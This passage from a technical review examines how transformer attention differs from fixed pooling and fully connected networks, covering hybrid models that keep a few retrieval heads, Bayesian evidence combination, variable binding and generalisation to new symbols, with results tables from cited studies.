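| Patterns from random vectors, alternate layers | 39.3 | 22.0% | 49.8% |
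| No mixing, alternate layers | 45.8 | 20.8% | 48.7% |

With fixed patterns in every layer, the models lost almost all their accuracy on LAMBADA, where the task is to predict the last word of a passage using broad context. The average score on seven tests of language understanding fell much less, but the standard model scored only 12 points above the 39.9% expected from guessing. The model with patterns from random vectors lost about a third of those 12 points.

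The results for alternate layers show that not every layer has to select by content. But when only the last layer had standard attention and the rest used patterns from random vectors, LAMBADA accuracy fell to zero, even though most other results stayed close to the standard model's. Average scores can therefore hide the loss of an ability that depends on finding particular words.

### Earlier models without attention

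Zhang, Loweimi and colleagues had already found, in *When Can Self-Attention Be Replaced by Feed Forward Layers?* (2020), that some attention layers do little mixing. In their 12-layer speech encoder, some heads in the top layer attended almost only to the current position. Replacing the top two attention layers with feedforward layers raised the character error rate only from 3.5% to 3.6%, while replacing the top six raised it to 4.2%.

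Other models dropped attention altogether. FNet mixed information across positions with a Fourier transform, and Synthesizer included versions with fixed matrices. Dong and colleagues describe both as competitive on some benchmarks. MLP-Mixer, introduced for images in 2021, alternates between MLPs that mix information across positions and MLPs that work within each position. Xue and colleagues point out that much of this work used encoders, which see the whole input at once, so the results may not carry over to models that predict the next token.

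### In-context learning without attention

Models without attention can also learn from examples in their input. Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, compared transformers, MLP-Mixers and plain MLPs, which are fully connected networks over the whole input. In the regression task, each input contains pairs $(x, y)$ that follow

$$y = x \cdot \beta + \text{noise}$$

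with a new $\beta$ every time, followed by an $x$ without its $y$. The model has to work out $\beta$ from the examples. With enough compute, all three architectures came close to the lowest possible error. Plain MLPs failed to learn the task with more than 26 examples, but Mixers stayed close to the optimum with much longer inputs.

The classification task was to label a new item using labelled examples of the same kind, and all three architectures did well given enough compute. On tasks such as finding the odd one out, plain MLPs did better than transformers while using less compute.

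This is possible because a network with fixed weights can still make the effect of one input depend on another. Fixed weights can compute $a + b$ and $a - b$, and nonlinear units can approximate their squares. The network can then multiply two inputs, which is also how a head compares a query with a key:

$$ab = \frac{(a+b)^2 - (a-b)^2}{4}$$

Mixers also learn their mixing weights and put nonlinear units between positions, so MixiT's failure at retrieval doesn't show that every architecture without attention would fail. But Tong and Pehlevan's tasks are much simpler than language. The inputs are mostly vectors of eight numbers in regular slots, whereas the relevant word in a text could be almost anywhere. Tong and Pehlevan leave open how MLPs would compare with transformers at scale on real tasks.

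### Keeping full attention in a few heads

Another approach is to keep full attention only in the heads that need it. The others can use a cheaper method such as linear attention, which replaces the growing list of keys and values with one matrix $S$ of fixed size. In its simplest form,

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t^\top v_t, \qquad \text{head}_t = q_t S_t = \sum_{j \le t} (q_t \cdot k_j)\, v_j$$

The weights $q_t \cdot k_j$ still depend on content, so this is not fixed pooling, but $S$ has limited capacity. If each key has 64 numbers, $S$ can store up to 64 pairs without error, provided the keys are orthogonal. With more pairs, retrieving one value also brings in parts of others. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) found that the number of pairs such models retrieved correctly grew roughly in proportion to the size of the state.

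Bick, Xing and Gu (2026), in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, zeroed each of the 512 heads in Llama-3.2-1B in turn and measured how much performance dropped on an artificial retrieval task. They kept the most important heads and replaced the rest with state-space components, which compress the past into a state of fixed size. They then trained the new model to imitate the original.

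| Test | No heads kept | 10 heads kept | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial retrieval | 13.2% | 99.0% | 99.3% |
| SWDE (extracting facts from web pages) | 27.7% | 71.1% | 78.6% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 39.2% | 42.1% | 46.0% |
| Six knowledge and common-sense tests, relative to the original | 101.4% | 101.3% | 100% |

Bick and colleagues report that keeping ten attention heads recovers 95% of the original model's average score on retrieval-heavy tasks. That average includes the task they used to choose the heads. On the other four tasks, the model scored 66% of the original's average with no heads kept and 93% with ten. The evidence is still strong, because scores on the six knowledge and common-sense tests hardly changed even with no heads kept.

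Overall prediction loss can also miss a weakness in retrieval. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* found that only about 1.7% of tokens in a sample of educational web text met its criteria for recall from context.

### Does it matter which heads stay?

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HydraHead*, compared well-chosen heads with random ones. Using activation patching, they found that only 29 of the 448 heads in Qwen3-1.7B were critical for retrieval, while 407 had almost no effect. Ten layers had both a critical head and several replaceable ones. They then kept full attention in a quarter of the heads, chosen in different ways, and used linear attention in the rest:

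| Heads that kept full attention | Retrieval, 16,000–32,000 tokens | Retrieval, 64,000–256,000 tokens | Hard reasoning | Easy reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same positions in every layer | 85.6% | 62.6% | 28.7% | 62.6% |
| Random within each layer | 87.1% | 65.3% | 27.9% | 63.0% |
| Random across the model | 59.4% | 33.0% | 26.2% | 62.4% |
| Highest-ranked within each layer | 91.1% | 65.2% | 31.9% | 62.2% |
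| Highest-ranked across the model | 98.7% | 81.7% | 31.7% | 62.7% |

The choice of heads greatly affected retrieval but had almost no effect on the easy tests. Some of the retrieval gain is expected, because Tan and colleagues ranked the heads using similar retrieval tasks.

Keeping only the critical heads would probably not be enough. When Tan and colleagues kept full attention in one head in eight, or about 56 heads, accuracy at the shorter lengths fell from 98.7% to 81.4%. Some of the 29 critical heads may have been among those replaced, because the ranking also took general ability into account. But spreading full attention across layers clearly helped too, since accuracy was 88.7% when every layer kept at least one head with full attention.

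All these hybrids had further training, which could have moved some retrieval into the remaining heads. Zhou and colleagues also tested RazorAttention, an older method that cuts most heads off from distant text without retraining. With 15% of heads still reading the full context, it scored 88.7 on the RULER benchmark at 32,000 tokens, compared with 89.7 for full attention. Most heads therefore seem to contribute little to long-range retrieval even before retraining.

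The other heads may still need weights that depend on content. In RazorAttention they select by content among nearby tokens, and in the other hybrids they use mechanisms that respond to content less precisely. They may also help the retrieval heads search. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that in hybrid models, linear-attention layers compute the query that softmax attention uses for retrieval. Replacing those layers with fixed mixing could therefore damage retrieval even if every retrieval head kept full attention.

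## Does attention combine evidence as Bayes' rule requires?

Models without learned attention do worst when the answer depends on finding particular words. Other predictions depend on many weak clues, and Bayes' rule gives the correct way to combine them. For a hypothesis $H$ and observations $x_1, \dots, x_n$ that are independent once we know whether $H$ is true, it can be written as

$$\log \frac{P(H \mid x_{1:n})}{P(\text{not } H \mid x_{1:n})} = \log \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{P(x_i \mid H)}{P(x_i \mid \text{not } H)}$$

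The left side is the log of the odds after the evidence, and the first term on the right is the log of the odds before it. Each observation adds its own log ratio. *Transformers are Bayesian Networks* (2026) traces this rule to Alan Turing's wartime work at Bletchley Park and to the statistician I. J. Good.

### Why an average loses the count

Suppose the odds start out even and two independent observations each favour $H$ by 4 to 1. Each has a log ratio of 1.39, and these add up to 2.77, or 16 to 1. A head whose values hold these log ratios, and which gives half its attention to each observation, outputs their average of 1.39, or 4 to 1. Ten such observations should give odds of about a million to one, but the head would still output 1.39.

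An attention sink, which otherwise lets a head do nothing, can restore the count. If the sink has a value of zero and the same score as each of $n$ observations, the observations get $n/(n+1)$ of the weight, and the head outputs $n/(n+1)$ of their mean. The output now grows with $n$, though it soon levels off. A higher sink score delays this. If the sink scores 5 more than each observation, the output is small but almost proportional to $n$, and values about 149 times as large bring it back to the right scale:

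| Observations | Correct total | Plain average | Sink with equal score | Sink scoring 5 more, larger values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 2.77 | 1.39 | 0.92 | 2.75 |
| 10 | 13.86 | 1.39 | 1.26 | 13.08 |

If the sink has the same score as each observation, the head can also output enough information to recover the exact sum of the log ratios. When each observation's value has a second entry of 1 and the sink's has a second entry of 0, the head's second output is $n/(n+1)$. Dividing the first output by one minus the second gives the sum. The head can't do this division itself, so a later MLP or normalisation step would have to approximate it.

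### When the weights should sum to one

Attention weights can also be probabilities. Suppose exactly one visible position holds the relevant information, but which one is uncertain. The positions' probabilities of being the right one should then sum to one. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (Chedid, 2026) gives assumptions under which a head's output is the posterior mean, the average of the values weighted by these probabilities. This holds, for example, if the query is the right position's key plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sqrt{d_k}$, all keys have the same length, and every position is equally likely beforehand.

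Softmax is therefore better suited to identifying which position is relevant than to measuring the total evidence. Chedid points out that even a correct posterior mean may not be enough for prediction. For example, the mean is 0 both when the value is certainly 0 and when it is equally likely to be 1 or −1.

### Constrained belief updating

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what a single attention layer could do in place of full Bayesian updating. They trained small one-layer transformers on a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between unobserved states and emits a token at each step. Their model had three states, each with its own token. At each step, it moved to each of the other two states with probability $x$ and otherwise stayed put. It then emitted the current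 state's token with probability $\alpha$, and otherwise one of the other two tokens.

The best predictor keeps a probability for each hidden state and revises all three after every token. Each revision starts from the result of the last one, but an attention layer reads all the tokens at once. Piotrowski and colleagues therefore proposed that attention adds a separate correction for each token:

$$b_i = \pi + \sum_{j \le i} \big(P(S_i \mid z_j) - \pi\big)$$

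Here $\pi$ is the belief before seeing any tokens, one third for each state, and $P(S_i \mid z_j)$ is the belief about the current state given only the token at position $j$. Older tokens are less informative about the current state, so the correction from the token $n$ positions back is multiplied by $(1-3x)^n$.

Take $\alpha = 0.6$ and $x = 0.15$, and suppose the same token keeps appearing. The probability of its state is then:

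| Times in a row | Sum of corrections | Full Bayesian updating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.747 | 0.735 |
| 3 | 0.827 | 0.789 |
| Many | 0.926 | 0.818 |

The sum is close at first, but it overshoots because it treats each token as if the others had not been seen. The sum can exceed 1 when states last longer.

The theory predicts that attention weights should fall by the same factor with each step back, here 0.55, and that the value vectors for the three tokens should point to the corners of a triangle. The trained models matched both predictions. For $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 0.6, the vectors after attention also formed the pattern that the sum of corrections predicts. After the MLP, they instead formed the pattern that full Bayesian updating predicts, so the MLP turned the sum into something close to the correct belief. The theory got the sign of the token embeddings wrong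 at the first two positions, and Piotrowski and colleagues don't know why.

When $x$ is above one third, $1-3x$ is negative and the corrections should alternate in sign. One head can't produce alternating signs because its attention weights are never negative. Models with one head did worse in these cases, while models with two heads used one for positive corrections and the other for negative corrections, and matched the theory.

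The counting problem hardly arises in this task because old evidence fades. With $x = 0.15$, the ideal weights 1, 0.55, 0.30 and so on add up to about 2.2 in any long text, so a softmax can match them if the values are scaled up by a constant. The head's attention weights also hardly depended on which tokens appeared, so it was close to fixed pooling. Its success shows that weighting by content isn't always necessary for good Bayesian prediction.

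### Matching the exact answer

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, tested harder cases using tasks whose exact Bayesian answer they could compute. Every sequence followed new rules, so the models couldn't memorise the answers. Three of the tasks were:

- **Elimination.** The model sees pairs from a random one-to-one mapping between 20 symbols and has to predict the output for a new input. Every unused output is equally likely, so after 16 pairs each of the remaining four has a probability of 25%.
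- **Hidden-state tracking.** The sequence starts with a description of a new hidden Markov model with five states, and the model has to track the state from the observations that follow.
- **Recall.** The model sees pairs of symbols, then has to give the partner of one of them.

They compared a transformer with Mamba, which updates a fixed-size state in a way that depends on the input, and with an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network. They also trained a fully connected network on the whole context, with almost exactly as many parameters as the transformer. For the first two tasks, the table gives the average error in the model's uncertainty, measured in bits:

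| Model | Elimination | Hidden-state tracking | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Fully connected | 1.85 | 0.40 | chance level |

The transformer's full probabilities were also close to the exact ones, which matters because a model can have the right amount of uncertainty and still favour the wrong answers. In a fourth task, linear regression from six examples, its predictions diverged from the exact ones by 0.034 nats, compared with 0.22 for the fully connected network.

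The elimination task barely tests counting, because a single pair rules out an output completely. Hidden-state tracking is a better test, since each observation only shifts the probabilities. On this task, the best transformer had an error of 0.000075 bits at the training length of 20 observations and 0.029 bits at 50. Its error at 20 was about 650 times smaller than that of the transformer in the table, which was almost the same size, so precision depends heavily on the setup.

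Attention in the upper layers helped the method work on longer sequences. Without attention in the top two layers, the error was 0.0016 bits at 20 observations but rose to 1.79 bits at 50. In the elimination task, Agarwal and colleagues also trained linear probes to read the correct uncertainty from the residual stream. Feedforward layers improved the readout most, which fits the finding that the MLP completed the update in the three-state task.

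The comparison with the fully connected network is strong evidence that architecture matters at this model size and with this training. It doesn't show that attention is the only solution, since Mamba did better on hidden-state tracking.

### Is it attention or content-based routing?

In the companion paper *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) credit a broader property that they call content-based value routing. A model has this property if the weights it uses to combine values depend on the content at each position, not only on the position itself. They count attention and Mamba as examples, and exclude fixed positional patterns and LSTMs. The paper reports hidden-state tracking errors of 0.049 bits for the transformer, 0.031 for Mamba and 0.416 for the LSTM.

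Agarwal and colleagues also derived how training shapes attention. Gradient descent raises the score of a position whose value reduces the loss more than the current weighted average does, and then adjusts that value to suit the queries that attend to it. The derivation covers a single softmax head, and they only conjecture that something similar happens in Mamba.

The definition separates Mamba from LSTMs less clearly than it seems to, because an LSTM's gates also depend on its input. An LSTM's memory can be written as a sum over earlier tokens, where each token's weight depends on the content between it and the current token, much as in Mamba's state. The two models do get different results, but this definition may not explain why.

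LSTMs may not be bad at tracking hidden states in general. *On Limitation of Transformer for Learning HMMs* (Hu, 2024) found that recurrent networks trained faster and were more accurate than transformers on every type of hidden Markov model tested. The results may differ because Agarwal, Dalal and Misra put new rules at the start of each sequence, so a network had to look up the rules as well as track the state. Their LSTM also failed at recall. They acknowledge that their results reflect what each architecture learned under standard training, not the limits of what it could do.

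### Keeping the sign but losing the amount

*Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) studies a task very similar to the example of two observations that each favour a hypothesis by 4 to 1. A cause is positive or negative with equal probability, and each of its two effects matches it with probability 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the context. The model sees the cause and both effects as three tokens in random order. When the probability of a match is 0.8, one positive effect favours a positive cause by 4 to 1, and two favour it by 16 to 1.

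Researchers trained 45 transformers with about 4,000 parameters each. Only one attention layer mattered in each model, and its attention weights depended only on position. When two tokens were present, each kept 54–57% of the effect it had by itself. A plain average would give 50%, and a sum would give 100%. After attention, the models represented the evidence as positive, negative or balanced. Two positive effects looked much the same as one, so attention had kept the sign of the evidence but not its amount.

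The final LayerNorm then restored most of the amount. Besides the evidence, each token's vector contains a part that identifies the token as the cause, the first effect or the second effect. These three identity vectors add up to zero, so the average of any two is half as long as one of them. LayerNorm divides by the size of the whole vector, so a smaller identity part makes the evidence larger.

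For example, suppose one effect leaves an evidence entry of 0.2 at right angles to an identity vector of length 1. The whole vector has length 1.02, and dividing by that length leaves evidence of 0.196. With two matching effects, the evidence entry is still 0.2, but the identity part has length 0.5. The whole vector then has length 0.54, and dividing by it gives evidence of 0.37, nearly twice as much as with one effect.

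In one context per model, Mohammadpour and Franke never trained the model to predict the cause from both effects. The models still applied the method in that context, but two matching effects counted for less than twice as much as one. Adding to the evidence direction by hand also shifted the predictions for the cause and the unseen effect roughly as Bayes' rule requires. The model as a whole therefore approximated Bayesian inference, even though its attention layer didn't. But this method relies on the tokens having different roles, and the models only had to count to two.

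### Counting coin tosses

Other small transformers count much further. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained one on sequences from coins that gave ones with a probability of either 0.2 or 0.8. Each one favours 0.8 by 4 to 1 and each zero favours 0.2 by the same ratio, so the correct odds depend on how many more ones than zeros there have been. They trained another model on coins whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1. If $n_1$ of the first $n$ tosses were ones, the correct probability of another is

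$$\frac{n_1 + 1}{n + 2}$$

This is 2/3 after a single 1 and 11/12 after ten 1s in a row, although the tosses average 1 in both cases. Both models followed the exact answers at every bias and length tested. On the coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8, the first model's total loss over 256 predictions was 2.293 bits lower than the second's, and the exact calculation gave a difference of 2.290 bits.

In the coin task, a model could get $n$ from the token's position. Position isn't enough if only some tokens are relevant, as when the next token depends on what followed earlier occurrences of the current one. Feder and Urbanke hypothesize that a head attends to those occurrences and that the weight left on the start token indicates how many there are, as in the sink example above. The feedforward layers would then turn the counts into a prediction. They caution that matching the Bayesian predictor's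 loss doesn't prove that a model computes probabilities the same way.

### From synthetic data to language models

If the source of each training sequence is drawn from a fixed distribution, the Bayesian predictor has the lowest possible average loss, whatever the architecture. A small transformer that comes close to this predictor therefore shows that it can represent and learn a good approximation, but not that attention is naturally Bayesian. When Feder and Urbanke changed the source partway through a sequence, their transformer adapted as slowly as a Bayesian predictor that assumed the source never changes.

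Nobody knows the correct distribution for language, so researchers can't compute the exact Bayesian answer for ordinary text. Evidence in a text also often overlaps. If two articles repeat the same press release, they should count as one observation, so a model should average their log ratios instead of adding them. Tasks with independent clues don't test whether a model can distinguish repeated evidence from independent evidence.

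Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, looked for signs of Bayesian updating in Pythia, Phi-2, Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek models. In one test, they gave the models up to eight labelled examples, such as "happy is positive", and compared the models' uncertainty about the next label with a simple Bayesian calculation. Most models' uncertainty followed the calculation, but with errors of 0.23 to 0.44 bits. These errors are large, since uncertainty about a choice between two labels is at most one bit.

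Agarwal and colleagues also found a direction in the last layer's value vectors that tracked the model's uncertainty. Removing it in Pythia-410M did not damage the Bayesian-like behaviour in proportion, so they concluded that the direction reflects uncertainty but isn't the only place the model represents it. Such a direction is weak evidence of Bayesian inference anyway, because any model's late vectors must contain information about how confident its prediction will be.

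One model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, had an error of 0.59 bits, and its uncertainty direction did not vary with the number of examples. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the compressed keys and values of its latent attention. But they tested no other model of that type, so another feature of the model may be the cause.

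## Is selecting by content a different kind of computation from pooling?

Selecting inputs by content doesn't guarantee that a model updates its beliefs as Bayes' rule requires. It could still be a different way of handling evidence, but that claim combines three questions:

1. Does the weight of an input depend on its relevance to the current query?
2. Does the same rule work for contents that the model never saw in training?
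3. Can anyone trace which input the output rests on?

### Relevance to the query

Fixed pooling ignores the query. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) works out how this affects the width a transformer needs for a lookup task, where the input lists keys with their values and the query is one of the keys. If a key has $m$ bits, there are $2^m$ possible queries, and a transformer that can only average needs a width that grows exponentially with $m$ to answer them all. A single head whose weights depend on content needs a width of only $m+2$.

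One objection is that this head still outputs a weighted average. It does, but the query determines the weights, so two queries on the same list can give opposite answers. With ten-bit keys, the proof needs attention scores no higher than about 17. Suppose a full match scores 17 and each wrong bit lowers the score by 3.4. If each of the 1,024 possible keys appears once, the matching key gets 72% of the weight. If every value is +1 or −1, the average has the same sign as the matching key's value, whatever the other 1,023 values are.

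Selection by content is a matter of degree. In the earlier example with values 9, 3 and 0, changing the query moved the output from 7.40 to 3.32. With scores a tenth as large, the same change would move it only from 4.34 to 3.93, both close to the plain average of 4.

Attention differs in kind from fixed pooling because its weights depend on the query. The output of a fully connected network can also depend on the query, though the network needs more weights or training examples to achieve this, so attention does not differ from it in kind in this respect.

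### Shea's distinction

Whether a rule works for new contents resembles a distinction in the philosophy of cognitive science. Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, starts from the premise that a good computational step leads from true inputs to outputs that are true or likely to be true. A step is content-specific if it does this only because of the particular contents of its input and output. For example, an image classifier learns to map certain images to the label "train", but that mapping doesn't determine which images should map to "cherry".

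A non-content-specific step works the same way whatever its contents are. We can infer from "All sparrows fly" and "Abe is a sparrow" that Abe flies, and the same inference works for robins. This inference does not need variables, since sparrows and Abe are specific contents. Algebra is also non-content-specific, but it uses variables. People also make content-specific inferences, such as going straight from "Fido is a dog" to "Fido barks" without thinking of the general premise that dogs bark.

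One of Shea's main examples from AI is a program that learns to play video games by storing each situation it encounters and the rewards that followed each action. In a new situation, it estimates the value of an action by averaging the rewards that followed that action in similar situations, weighted by similarity. The calculation is the same for every situation, so Shea counts it as non-content-specific.

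This is very close to the formula for an attention head, with the new situation as the query, the stored situations as keys and the rewards as values. It also shows that a weighted average can be non-content-specific. Shea doesn't make the comparison with attention himself, so it extends his argument. He discusses transformers only briefly, treating GPT-3 as a system that handles long inputs through a huge set of learned input-output dispositions. He also cites evidence that some transformer components do "relatively non-content-specific" things, such as attending to the object of a sentence.

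Every neural network multiplies and adds in the same way for all inputs, so attention's fixed formula doesn't determine whether a head's computation is content-specific. Shea's distinction applies at a higher level, to the patterns of activity that represent something, and he considers it an empirical question which steps at that level are content-specific. Trained heads include both kinds. An induction head that matches any repeated token is close to non-content-specific, while a head whose OV circuit turns "France" into "Paris" is content-specific.

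A plain average is also non-content-specific by the same definition, because it treats all values alike. Shea's distinction separates general rules, which both attention and pooling can follow, from mappings that a network has to learn case by case. It therefore does not separate attention from pooling.

### Following chains of variables

Variable binding, which means linking a variable to a value, is a standard example of a general rule. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a 12-layer transformer on programs with 16 assignments and a final query. In a shorter program such as "b = 8, q = b, z = q", the model must follow three steps to get from z to 8. The actual programs had chains of up to four steps and included other chains as distractors.

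The model went through three phases:

| Training steps | Accuracy | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 800 | about 12% | guessed a digit |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | up to 56% | mostly gave the number on the first or second line |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | up to more than 99% | followed the chain |

The researchers used activation patching to see how the final model did this, substituting vectors from a run in which the 8 was a different digit. In a program like this one, the value appeared at the 8, then at the "b" in "q = b", then at the "q" in "z = q", and finally at the query. Patching individual heads showed which ones moved the value. One head in layer 8 took part in two steps of the chain, which suggests that the model reuses the same operation.

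Digits and variable names also occupied separate parts of the residual stream. Swapping only the digit part had the predicted effect 92% of the time, and swapping only the name part 87% of the time. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model uses the stream as addressable memory, in which heads look up a variable and fetch its value.

The rule also worked beyond the training data. A model trained without 10% of the possible variable-number pairs did about as well as the original. The original model also handled chains of up to 13 steps, as long as the answer was not on the first two lines. These tests used new combinations of familiar letters and digits, so they don't show that the rule works for new symbols.

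The model kept the first-line shortcut alongside the general rule. When the answer was on the first line, the model often moved the number straight to the end of the program in an early layer. Accuracy on these programs dropped sharply when they were much shorter or longer than those in training, so the shortcut worked reliably only at familiar lengths.

### Applying a function without representing its meaning

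Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), in *Circuit explained*, studied a small transformer that learns made-up functions from examples in its prompt. Suppose the prompt defines A as red, B as blue and D as pink, and shows that "B S D" gives "pink blue pink". The model then has to work out that "A S B" gives "blue red blue". It does so by keeping track of positions:

1. In the example, the first "pink" comes from D, the third token, so heads attach "third" to that "pink".
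2. In the question, B is the third token, so heads attach "third" to "blue".
3. To produce the first word of the answer, a head looks for the colour marked "third" and copies "blue". The model repeats this for the other words.

None of these steps needs a representation of what S does, and linear probes could not identify the function from the model's internal vectors. When the researchers swapped the position information of the two arguments, the output head attended to the other colour, as predicted, and accuracy fell from 94% to 76%. Tang and colleagues think accuracy didn't fall further because other heads do similar work.

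The circuit works for many functions and colours, but only in one format. Moving the function symbol from second place to first, as in "S A B", reduced accuracy to chance.

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports a related process in Llama3-70B. The prompts contained random words in the pattern ABA or ABB, and the model had to complete a new example. Early heads represented words by their role, A or B. Middle heads predicted the next role, and later heads fetched the word with that role. The middle heads were largely the same as the function vector heads, so this model probably does represent the task itself.

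The role representations still contained some information about the specific words. Yang and colleagues suggest this might explain why a model's reasoning can depend on the subject matter even when the logic is the same. Being content-specific is therefore partly a matter of degree, even within one head.

Language models can also bind items by their order, which *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes as a common finding. When a prompt lists several boxes and the fruit in each, the model can identify box B as the second box and then retrieve the second fruit. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) describes two other mechanisms, one based on the identity of the queried item and one on the target itself, so binding can also depend on content.

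The clearest evidence that a key can act as an address comes from an experiment on a vision-language model. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) asked the model for the colour of one of four objects in an image. When they swapped the position information in the keys of two objects, the model gave the other object's colour in about 93–99% of cases.

### Symbols that never appeared in training

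New symbols are a harder test than new combinations of familiar ones. Suppose a network learns to label AA and BB as "same" and AB and BA as "different", and then sees CC and CD for the first time. In *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023) prove that standard fully connected networks fail such tests, no matter how much data they train on.

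Such a network has separate weights for each position, so training never connects C in the first position with C in the second. Swapping the weights for C and D in the second position only would not have changed how training went, so the network has no basis for treating CC differently from CD.

A transformer uses the same embedding for C in both positions. Even if that embedding is random, its dot product with itself is larger than its typical dot product with another symbol's embedding, so the model can detect the match. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that a wide enough one-layer transformer generalises to new symbols if its training data is large and varied enough. In their proof, only the last layer is trained and the attention weights stay random.

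Transformers can recognise a new symbol more easily than they can write it. The same paper proves that transformers with large embeddings fail to copy a symbol they have never seen. Adding a learned multiple of the identity matrix to the OV circuit fixes this, because the head can then pass on a vector unchanged. A similar addition to the QK circuit reduced the data needed for reasoning tasks by about a factor of ten.

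General rules don't always require attention. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained a transformer and a fully connected network on the ABA and ABB patterns. They changed the network's internal representation of a word's role from A to B, or the reverse, and measured how often the answer changed to the one the other rule would give. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, the answer changed this way 100% of the time in both networks. The main difference was that the transformer reached its highest accuracy after about 20,000 steps, compared with 40,000 for the fully connected network.

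The variety of the training data made a much larger difference. In transformers tested when they first reached 95% accuracy, the same intervention worked as follows:

| Vocabulary | Number of rules | Answers that changed as predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0% |
| 100 | 2 | 5% |
| 100 | 10 | 95% |
| 500 or more | 2 | close to 100% |

This doesn't contradict the proof about fully connected networks. All of Li and Webb's tokens had appeared in training, and their fully connected network used the same embedding table at every position. Tong and Pehlevan's networks could also classify new groups of points from labelled examples, but those points were vectors in the same space as the training data. There too, the fully connected network needed somewhat more varied data than the transformer.

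Another objection is that a transformer's matching rule is only a learned disposition. Shea accepts that every computational step realises some disposition, and that networks can learn non-content-specific ones. The relevant question is whether the disposition works for contents it wasn't trained on. Training can produce a general rule, a shortcut or both, so attention heads don't guarantee generality.

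Attention and fully connected networks therefore differ in kind only when the symbols are completely new and the fully connected network doesn't share embeddings across positions. For familiar symbols in new combinations or roles, they differ in degree. Generality doesn't distinguish attention from fixed pooling, because an average also works for any values.

### Tracing an output to its inputs

A head's output is a sum with one term for each position, so its direct sources are easy to list. The same is true of a plain average, which has even simpler weights, but attention has the advantage that its terms can be very unequal. If one position supplies 90% of the output, it is useful to trace the output to that position, whereas an average of 1,000 similar inputs depends a little on each of them.

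This advantage shrinks over several layers because each position comes to hold information from many others, so attention weights no longer reliably show where information came from. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) describes heads in a Pythia model that seemed to attend to the right city when the task was to name the city linked to a person, but that hurt performance. They were mainly attention sinks, and their attention to the city was secondary.

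Wu, Geiger and Millière could trace values reliably because they intervened on the model instead of relying on its attention weights. A transformer makes such interventions easier by keeping a separate vector for each position. Li and Webb's fully connected network combines all positions in one vector, and they leave open how it carries out the rule. But researchers can change an input to any network and see how the output changes, so the difference in how easily values can be traced is one of degree.

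### Do transformers have the wrong format?

In *What do Language Models Model?*, Klein (2025) argues that transformers can't process language as people do, because they represent it in the wrong format. A format here is a way of structuring information, such as a set, a list or a tree. He thinks cognitive science has shown that human language needs formats with more structure than a list. Like Grindrod's theory of meaning, his argument relies more on the transformer architecture than on what trained models do.

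Without a causal mask or position information, shuffling a transformer's input shuffles its output in the same way, so the basic format is an unordered collection. A causal mask adds order, but it gives "fish" the same vector in "To fish, you need a rod" and "To fish, you are a giant", although it is a verb in the first sentence and a noun in the second. Klein concludes that the format is at most a list, since building a tree would require linking later words to earlier structures.

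However, a list can store a tree if later items link to earlier ones. In the program "b = 8, q = b, z = b", both q and z link back to b. Adding another line creates a new branch without changing anything before it, which is compatible with the mask. Klein accepts that such a scheme is possible but says he sees no obvious mechanism for it in transformers. The heads that follow variable assignments are one mechanism, and they work even when several chains branch from the same variable.

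This reply has limits. Linear probes recovered at most 31% of the assigned values from the variable-binding model, so the model apparently follows only the links it needs rather than storing the whole program as a tree. The programs are also much simpler than natural language, where one word may need links to many others.

Klein calls his paper an archived draft that he isn't entirely happy with, though he stands by its general argument. If he is right, transformers process language differently from people. Attention would still differ from fixed pooling, because selecting an item by content requires no more structure than a list.
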